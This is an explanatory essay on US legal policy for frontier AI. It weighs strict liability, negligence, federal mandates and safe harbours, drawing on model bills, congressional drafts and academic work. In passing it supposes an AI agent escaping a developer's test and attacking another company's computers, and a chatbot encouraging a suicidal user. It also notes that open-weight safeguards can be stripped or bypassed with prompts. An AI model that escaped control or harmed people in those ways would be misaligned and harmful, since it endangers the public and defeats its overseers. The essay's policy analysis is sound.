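The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, has written two model bills for legislatures to adopt. The first would impose strict liability for catastrophes. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), it would apply if a frontier model did any of the following, in one event or over 12 months:

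- killed at least 100 people
- seriously injured at least 500
- caused at least $1 billion of property damage
- significantly disrupted critical infrastructure.

Victims would have to prove that the model caused the harm, but not that the developer was careless or the model defective. The bill covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so it could miss capable models that needed less computing. A developer that released a model's weights would remain strictly liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes, including those caused by other people's modified versions. Businesses and individuals that only use a model would be exempt, and developers could not use contracts to pass the cost on to them.

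Under the bill's $1 billion threshold, victims of a model that did $900 million of property damage would have to prove negligence or a defect, but they would not if the damage reached $1 billion. Because the bill applies only to very large harms, it is most likely to apply when a developer cannot pay in full, yet its listed key provisions do not include compulsory insurance.

The second model bill, the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, would apply even without a catastrophe. It would classify a frontier model as a product and its developer as the manufacturer, unless someone else caused the harm by altering the model in an unforeseeable way. The victim would still have to prove a defect. To decide whether the model was defective, a court would consider whether people could realistically monitor and stop it, whether the developer had reasonable safeguards against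 theft and misuse, and how rigorous and independent the developer's testing was.

To counter developers' advantage in information, this bill would also require them to keep test results, logs and incident reports for at least six years. If relevant records were missing, the court could presume that they would have counted against the developer. The bill defines a frontier model, with no minimum amount of computing, as any model that can handle at least two kinds of mental task and could cause death or severe psychological harm if it ran without meaningful human control. That could cover many ordinary chatbots, so this bill would help families like the Raines more than the first bill would.

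### Proposals for federal mandates

Several proposals in Congress would create federal safety duties, often in exchange for limiting state laws. In June 2026, Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte released a draft that would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. It would also bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models," according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group's complaint that the plan does too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

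Such a provision could affect liability too. Ordinary negligence law applies to everyone, not just AI developers, so it would probably remain in force. A state law based on either of the Future of Life Institute's bills would single out frontier developers, so a court might decide that the federal law overrides it.

Senators John Thune and Ted Cruz, both Republicans, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, have been negotiating a bill that would go further than existing state laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that the bill would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would override state AI laws. The senators had not published a text by mid-September,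 and their main disagreement was over who should run the safety tests. *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (Law360) reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published her own framework for catastrophic risks on the day Trahan released the CLAIM Act.

Anthropic has proposed several versions of a federal mandate. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, proposed giving the government power to stop or discourage the release of a model that carries a significant risk of catastrophe. Quartz (2026) reports that the proposal also included compulsory independent testing. It would cover models trained with more than 10^25 operations if the developer earned over $500 million a year from AI or spent over $1 billion on research and development.

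A draft bill from Anthropic that leaked in October would have given the government much narrower power to block models. *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) says the government could have stopped a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion of damage. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the bill might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it already is. The requirement that the risk be imminent supports this criticism, since a model could make a biological weapon much easier to build without anyone being able to show that an attack was close. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*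 (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic said it would revise the draft.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed a stronger plan with five elements. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes the details:

1. Developers would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or started using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
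2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test every frontier model. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
3. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the same access as employees.
4. A much more capable model could not help to build its successors until a waiting period had passed.
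5. The law would moderate how fast AI capabilities advance across the industry.

This plan would fill two of the gaps in current law by covering internal models and letting the government act before any harm. Amodei suggests a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days for the fourth element, while Anthropic has so far voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait. Amodei opposes a general pause in AI development.

Amodei also supports combining mandates with liability. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as writing that regulation should add to existing liability without weakening it, and that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas. Axios reported in December that Sacks had called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was shaping the rules to suit itself. Large developers can afford evaluators and audits more easily than small ones,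 though a high revenue threshold would exempt most small companies.

None of these federal proposals had become law by early December 2026. Bills that do not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January will have to be reintroduced in the next one, in which Democrats will control both chambers. Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, told Stanton that some Republicans might now cooperate on AI safety. Steven Cohen of Columbia University expects Trump to veto any new regulation, and overriding a veto requires a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

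## Which mix of mandates and liability suits frontier models?

The best mix depends on the harm. Liability can be the main control when a chatbot injures its user, but a costly cyberattack calls for both liability and mandates. For a catastrophe that would bankrupt the developer or stop the courts from working, mandates have to come first. Most legal scholars who write about frontier AI want some of each, but they disagree about which to rely on more.

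### Gap-filler or centrepiece?

Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) argue in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that tort law should play a supporting role to regulation. Everyone already has a general duty not to injure others through carelessness, so the threat of a suit can restrain developers until legislatures pass proper safety rules. Once those rules exist, a developer that breaks one risks damages as well as a fine, which helps when officials cannot easily detect violations. Lobbyists may also find it harder to influence courts in 50 states than a single agency. Van der Merwe and colleagues would probably choose regulation if they could have only one tool, because liability deters too little when victims cannot trace the harm or the company cannot pay.

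*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil 2024) gives liability the main role. A developer earns the profits from a risky model while outsiders bear much of the risk, and economists often recommend a tax in such cases. A carbon tax works because a tonne of carbon dioxide does about the same damage whoever emits it, even though nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular power station. Weil thinks that with AI, nobody can say in advance how much risk a training run adds, but people will often be able to trace the harm to a particular system afterwards.

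That is a good argument for harm done by an agent on the developer's own servers, where there are logs, but a much weaker one for a fraudulent email that any of a dozen models could have written.

Weil's best argument for strict liability is that it encourages developers to invent new precautions. A regulator can require only known precautions, and nobody knows how to make very capable AI reliably safe. Under strict liability, a developer that found a better method would pay less in damages. Negligence gives less of an incentive, because courts mostly ask whether a company used established methods. Weil rejects America's nuclear law as a model for the same reason. Congress could cap liability and rely on detailed rules because engineers knew how to make a reactor safe.

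But a developer's own saving in damages may be smaller than the total value of the discovery. Suppose a $100 million research project would prevent $60 million of expected damages at each of five developers. The project is worth $300 million in total, but no developer would pay for it alone if the others could copy the result for free. In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) acknowledges this weakness and recommends prizes and subsidies for safety research.

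He accepts that liability has other limits. Governments are often immune from suits, so liability would do little if a state took over the leading AI companies. A foreign developer with no assets in the victim's country can ignore a judgment. Some harms also follow from a chain of causes too long for a lawsuit to address. For example, if Meta published a model's weights, Chinese companies might learn from them, and OpenAI might then rush out a dangerous model to stay ahead. Nobody could realistically sue Meta for the damage. His proposal for punitive damages after near misses also fails if a catastrophe comes without warning.

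Putting regulation first also has a weakness, because someone has to know what to require. American legislatures have mostly avoided this problem by asking developers to disclose their plans and report incidents. Negligence law therefore still determines how careful a developer must be, even in states with a frontier AI law, and tort law is filling a larger gap than one might expect from the number of new statutes.

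Liability can also make a company more reckless after a disaster. Ramakrishnan, who now considers mandates urgent, warns that a developer facing ruin may "gamble for resurrection". Suppose a developer has $50 billion and expects to owe $80 billion when a case ends. It could rush out a new model with a 20% chance of earning $60 billion and an 80% chance of causing $30 billion of harm. A solvent company would refuse, because it would lose $12 billion on average. The ruined company would accept, because it keeps $30 billion if the gamble works and otherwise goes bankrupt, as it would have anyway. A negligence rule reduces this danger somewhat, since the company may still hope to win the case and won't want to look reckless to the jury. A regulator with the power to block the release could prevent the gamble.

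### Three risks compared

The table rates three risks from frontier models on the four conditions and on reversibility. The ratings are judgements, because nobody has measured these conditions for frontier AI.

| | Harm to a user | Costly cyberattack | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Example** | A chatbot encourages a suicidal user | An agent, or a criminal using one, shuts down a chain of hospitals | A criminal uses a model to start a pandemic |
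| **Probability of suit** | Fair: relatives can often read the chats, but causation is hard to prove | Good if the developer's own agent did it and left logs, poor if a criminal did | Unknown, and of little use to victims |
| **Ability to pay** | Good for large developers, poor for start-ups | Good for large developers unless the damage is extreme | Very poor |
| **Diffuseness** | Low | Mixed: some large losses and many small ones | Very high |
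| **Information** | The developer knows most, but a jury can read a transcript | Developers and security agencies each know part | Nobody knows the probability |
| **Reversibility** | None for a death, but the developer can fix the model for other users | Fair: victims can usually restore their systems | None |
| **Best mix** | Liability, plus duties to keep logs and report incidents | Security and monitoring standards, plus liability | Testing and a power to stop dangerous models, plus liability for near misses |

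For harm to users, the main question is which form of liability to choose. Weil prefers strict liability, partly because it is easier for courts to apply. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence, because it lets courts consider a model's benefits to people other than the developer. Strict liability could also cost the public more than it saves. As Geistfeld points out in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, many victims already have health insurance. If the developer's insurer covers the same injuries, customers pay for cover twice. Strict liability that prevented $10 million of injuries but added $15 million to insurance costs would leave people worse off.

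Ramakrishnan's proposal to let some victims reach a jury without further evidence of carelessness is a reasonable compromise. It would apply when a model did something that would be a crime or a serious civil wrong if a human did it, or violated a clear expectation of safety. A patient harmed by debatable advice about a headache would probably still have to prove negligence in the usual way.

Liability for a cyberattack depends partly on who controlled the AI. If an agent escapes from a developer's test and attacks another company, there is no customer to blame. But the victim may have lost only money, and negligence law often does not compensate purely financial losses. Ramakrishnan proposes that courts borrow from the criminal law on hacking, so that a developer that carelessly released a model would owe damages if the model broke into computers in a way that would be a crime if a person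 did it.

Schwarcz and Wolff point out that if a criminal carries out the attack, the victim may never find out that AI was involved. The threat of a suit is therefore weak. A mandate could require developers to watch for suspicious accounts and protect their models' weights from theft. Even Weil sees a case for some rules and government help here, because a private company may be unable to keep out another country's hackers.

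No damages award could repair the harm from a catastrophe, so the law has to try to prevent one. A regulator cannot write a complete list of precautions, but it can require tests, give outsiders access and delay a release until the results are in. A 60-day wait that deprived the public of $10 billion in benefits would break even if it cut the chance of a $5 trillion disaster by 0.2 percentage points. Experts disagree about whether any particular wait would do that. But releasing a safe model two months late does less lasting harm than a pandemic, which nobody can undo.

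Of the proposals in Congress, the CLAIM Act would mainly help victims of cyberattacks, while the Senate plan to let the government block unsafe models matters most for catastrophes. Abraham and Sharkey also favour different legal rules for different AI harms, and they think blanket immunity would usually be unworkable.

### Should obeying a mandate protect a developer from lawsuits?

A jurisdiction that uses both tools has to decide whether a developer that obeyed the mandate can still lose in court. By default, American courts treat compliance as evidence of reasonable care, but the victim can argue that a careful company would have done more. A compliance defence removes or reduces the liability. Federal approval protects the makers of some medical devices from many suits, for instance, but the Supreme Court refused similar protection to drug makers in 2009.

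Schwartzstein and Shleifer modelled when such a defence is efficient, assuming that courts make mistakes and that a company keeps only part of the benefit its activity brings to society. A careful company may then abandon a useful project for fear that a court will wrongly find it negligent.

They use the example of a nuclear plant, which is easier to follow with some invented numbers. Suppose a plant would bring society $100 million of benefits, and an accident would do $1 billion of harm. A safely designed plant has a 1% chance of an accident. An unsafely designed one has a 4% chance, unless its owner spends $10 million on precautions that lower it to 1%. The owner of an unsafe plant should take these precautions, because they prevent $30 million of expected harm, but the owner of a safe plant should not, because they would make no difference there.

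After an accident, a court judges whether the owner took the precautions, but it gets this wrong in 20% of cases, in either direction. The owner of a safe plant therefore expects to pay 1% × 20% × $1 billion, or $2 million. If the owner would earn only $500,000 from the plant, it won't build. Society then loses $90 million, which is the plant's $100 million benefit minus $10 million of expected harm.

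Lowering damages for everyone would not solve the problem. The owner of an unsafe plant will take precautions only if damages are at least $312.5 million, and at that level the owner of a safe plant still expects to pay $625,000.

A regulator can help by classifying designs before anyone builds. If it exempts from liability the designs it considers safe, the owner of the safe plant goes ahead. But the regulator will sometimes exempt an unsafe plant, whose owner then skips the precautions. That plant causes $40 million of expected harm, which is still less than its $100 million benefit. Schwartzstein and Shleifer show that full exemption is best in this situation, provided the regulator is accurate enough to be worth having.

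Now suppose an accident would do $3 billion of harm. A careless owner of an unsafe plant would cause $120 million of expected harm, so society would be better off without that plant. Approved companies should then face lower damages, but not zero. With damages of $200 million, the owner of a safe plant expects to pay $400,000 and still builds. The careless owner of an unsafe plant expects to pay $6.4 million, because that owner is more likely to have an accident and to lose in court. This would keep out unsafe plants with small profits.

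The test for full exemption is whether society would want the activity even from a careless company. Schwartzstein and Shleifer think some vaccines and treatments for dying patients may pass this test, but aircraft maintenance does not. They conclude that full exemption "should be quite rare".

A frontier model might pass the test for ordinary mistakes, such as errors in the code it writes, because its benefits are so large. It would fail the test for help with a biological weapon. Any exemption for developers should therefore cover minor harms rather than catastrophes.

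Even the case for regulating minor harms is uncertain. The model supports regulation over courts only if the regulator makes fewer mistakes, and a regulator has to judge a frontier AI system before anyone has seen it in real use. The model also assumes that the state cannot subsidise companies. Weil replies that it can, and that subsidising useful AI directly is better than letting every developer avoid the cost of its accidents.

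### Ball's safe harbour

Ball (2025) proposes a broader exemption, known as a safe harbour, in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. A government commission would license several private bodies to set safety standards. Developers could choose one of these bodies, submit to yearly audits and receive a certificate. In return, nobody could sue them in tort over harm caused by customers who misused their models.

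A developer would lose the protection if it were reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The protection would never cover harm from the developer's own use of a model, such as when an agent escapes from a test. Consumer protection and civil rights laws would still apply.

Ball compares AI to electricity and the telephone. People defrauded over the phone cannot sue the phone company. Intelligence has even more uses, so he fears that a court could call almost any misuse foreseeable. Plaintiffs would also tend to sue the richest company involved. The AI agent Manus, for example, came from a Chinese start-up but used models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If it had harmed someone in America, Anthropic would have been the easiest company to sue, however small its part in the harm.

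The comparison with the telephone is only partly convincing. A phone company has little practical way to notice fraud, whereas an AI developer can train a model to refuse requests for malware and close the accounts of customers who keep asking.

Because the scheme is voluntary, developers will not join if complying costs much more than the exemption is worth to them. Suppose a developer has $20 billion, and there is a 1% chance that a customer will use its model to do $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 billion, but even if the developer were certain to be sued, it would expect to pay only $200 million. It would refuse a certificate that cost much more than that, unless the certificate also attracted customers, as Ball expects. Unlike a compulsory standard, a voluntary scheme therefore has much the same weakness as liability when the developer cannot pay for the harm.

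Ball also considers ending the protection above a threshold, such as $500 million of property damage. That would fit Schwartzstein and Shleifer's model better, because developers would remain liable for the largest harms. But a developer may be unable to pay for the very largest harms, so those would still require a mandate.

### When a weak standard becomes a shield

Standard-setting bodies might compete for customers by being lenient. To deter this, Ball proposes that the government could revoke a negligent body's licence, and every developer it had certified would then lose its protection from lawsuits. Developers would therefore have a reason to avoid a lax body, in case another of its clients caused a disaster. The threat is less credible if one body certifies most of the industry, because officials may hesitate to expose all the leading companies to lawsuits at once.

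The standard could be set low, as in Illinois's SB 3444, which OpenAI backed. Under the bill, a developer would not be liable for "critical harms" if it did not cause them intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report before releasing the model. Critical harms are at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of property damage, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*, which also describes the conditions. Experts told Fortune (2026) that this was a "very low" bar and that the bill was unlikely to pass.

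By Schwartzstein and Shleifer's test, the bill's exemption was backwards. It would have protected developers from claims over the largest harms, where society has the least reason to tolerate carelessness, and left them liable for smaller ones.

Even a strict standard can become weak as AI improves. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that a liability shield gives developers less reason to go beyond the rules, and could freeze safety practices while researchers still understand little about the risks. If a better test appeared a year after the regulator wrote its standard, a shielded developer could ignore the test without fear of a lawsuit.

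A partial defence would do less damage. Ball mentions a presumption that a certified developer took reasonable care, which a victim could overturn with evidence. A legislature could withhold the presumption from developers that hid test results or incidents. Van der Merwe and colleagues similarly suggest that investigating and documenting a risk should count as evidence that the developer was careful. That would reduce the incentive not to look for dangers, which is one of liability's worst effects on frontier developers.

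### Which lessons carry over from deepfakes?

Governments have tried more rules on synthetic media than on frontier models, and some of what they have learned applies to both.

Anyone who has the weights of an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, often with very little computing, as Ball notes. Mandating these safeguards has the same weakness as mandating labels that people can remove. Customers of a model that runs only on the developer's servers cannot remove its safeguards, although they may bypass them with prompts. A mandate for open-weight models therefore has to apply before release. It should require tests of the model without its safeguards, since a criminal would use that version.

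Victims of deepfakes and hackers often gain nothing from suing an anonymous or penniless user. This is a strong argument for letting them sue a developer that could have prevented the misuse, and so against a broad safe harbour. That argument doesn't apply when a developer's own agent causes the harm. In the 2026 incidents, the affected governments knew whom to hold responsible as soon as the developers told them.

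Regulators also find it easier to supervise a few large platforms than millions of users. Frontier AI is at least as concentrated, which is one reason Ball gives for focusing on it. He would regulate whole companies rather than individual models, because developers update their models almost weekly and a threshold that covers only the best models today will soon cover many ordinary ones. But the advantage of having few companies to supervise may be temporary. Ball expected in 2025 that any given AI capability would become about ten times cheaper within roughly a year. Rules for five companies may therefore only delay the spread of a dangerous capability.

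The comparison with deepfakes is also misleading because the owner of a nudification site may be anonymous and have little money, whereas frontier developers are few, well known and rich. Liability should therefore work better against them for ordinary harms.

For catastrophes, the difference favours mandates. Legislators wrote rules on deepfakes after seeing many of them, and they can amend a rule that fails. The worst harm from a frontier model may have no precedent, so legislators would have to rely on tests and near misses. They would also struggle to tell whether a rule was working, because researchers cannot count the catastrophes that a testing requirement prevented. A labelling rule is easier to check, since researchers can upload 59 AI-generated files and count how many get a label.

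### Small developers, innovation and open-weight models

Mandates burden small companies most, because much of the cost of compliance does not depend on a company's size. A $2 million audit would take 0.02% of a company's annual revenue if that revenue is $10 billion, but 20% if it is $10 million. This is why several laws exempt companies with revenue below $500 million. Liability has no such exemption, but a small company whose product does little harm will usually have little to pay.

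Legal uncertainty may still hurt small developers. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas supported a federal moratorium on state AI rules, arguing that different liability rules in each state would put smaller developers at a disadvantage. Weil wrote *The Case for AI Liability* in response.

The best evidence on small firms comes from other industries. When Texas required oil producers to buy bonds, many small producers left the market, but those with the worst environmental records were among the most likely to leave. The public could also benefit if AI start-ups left because they could not pay for the harm they might do. But start-ups may also develop new ideas, so losing them could be worse for the public than losing small oil producers.

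Liability can also affect businesses that only use AI. By April 2026, state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) from CSIS, a Washington think tank. CSIS argues that many American companies effectively cannot do what they cannot insure. This makes slower adoption plausible, but the approvals do not show how many companies have given up using AI.

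Liability has driven useful products away before. Ball recalls that makers of vaccines, aircraft and sports equipment struggled to get affordable insurance in the 1980s. Congress responded by creating a compensation fund for vaccine injuries. He cites estimates that about 85% of the fund's spending reaches victims, compared with roughly half of the money from tort suits. A similar fund for frequent but modest AI injuries could compensate victims at lower cost than lawsuits, but developers' contributions would need to depend on their safety records to give them a reason to be careful.

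Weil argues that, for the same reduction in risk, mandates slow innovation at least as much as liability does, because regulators will make some rules too strict and others too lax. The evidence from other industries is mixed. Lawsuits reduced innovation in medical implants but also seem to have led companies to develop safer medical devices. Neither result shows how a frontier developer would respond to liability.

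Open-weight models are the hardest case. Ball fears that any liability for misuse would in practice be strict liability for their developers, because a plaintiff could always argue that keeping the weights private would have been safer. Ramakrishnan's version of negligence partly addresses this, since a court could weigh the added danger of releasing the weights against the benefits to researchers and other companies. Weil thinks direct regulation of open-weight models may be warranted, because liability cannot cover some of the harm they do, such as speeding up a race between developers.

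A mandate could require a developer to offer a highly capable model through its own servers for some months before publishing the weights. The developer could learn from its logs how people tried to misuse the model, and a regulator could use this evidence to decide whether to allow the release. The delay would hold back open research, and it would be hard to justify for a model no more dangerous than models that are already available to download.
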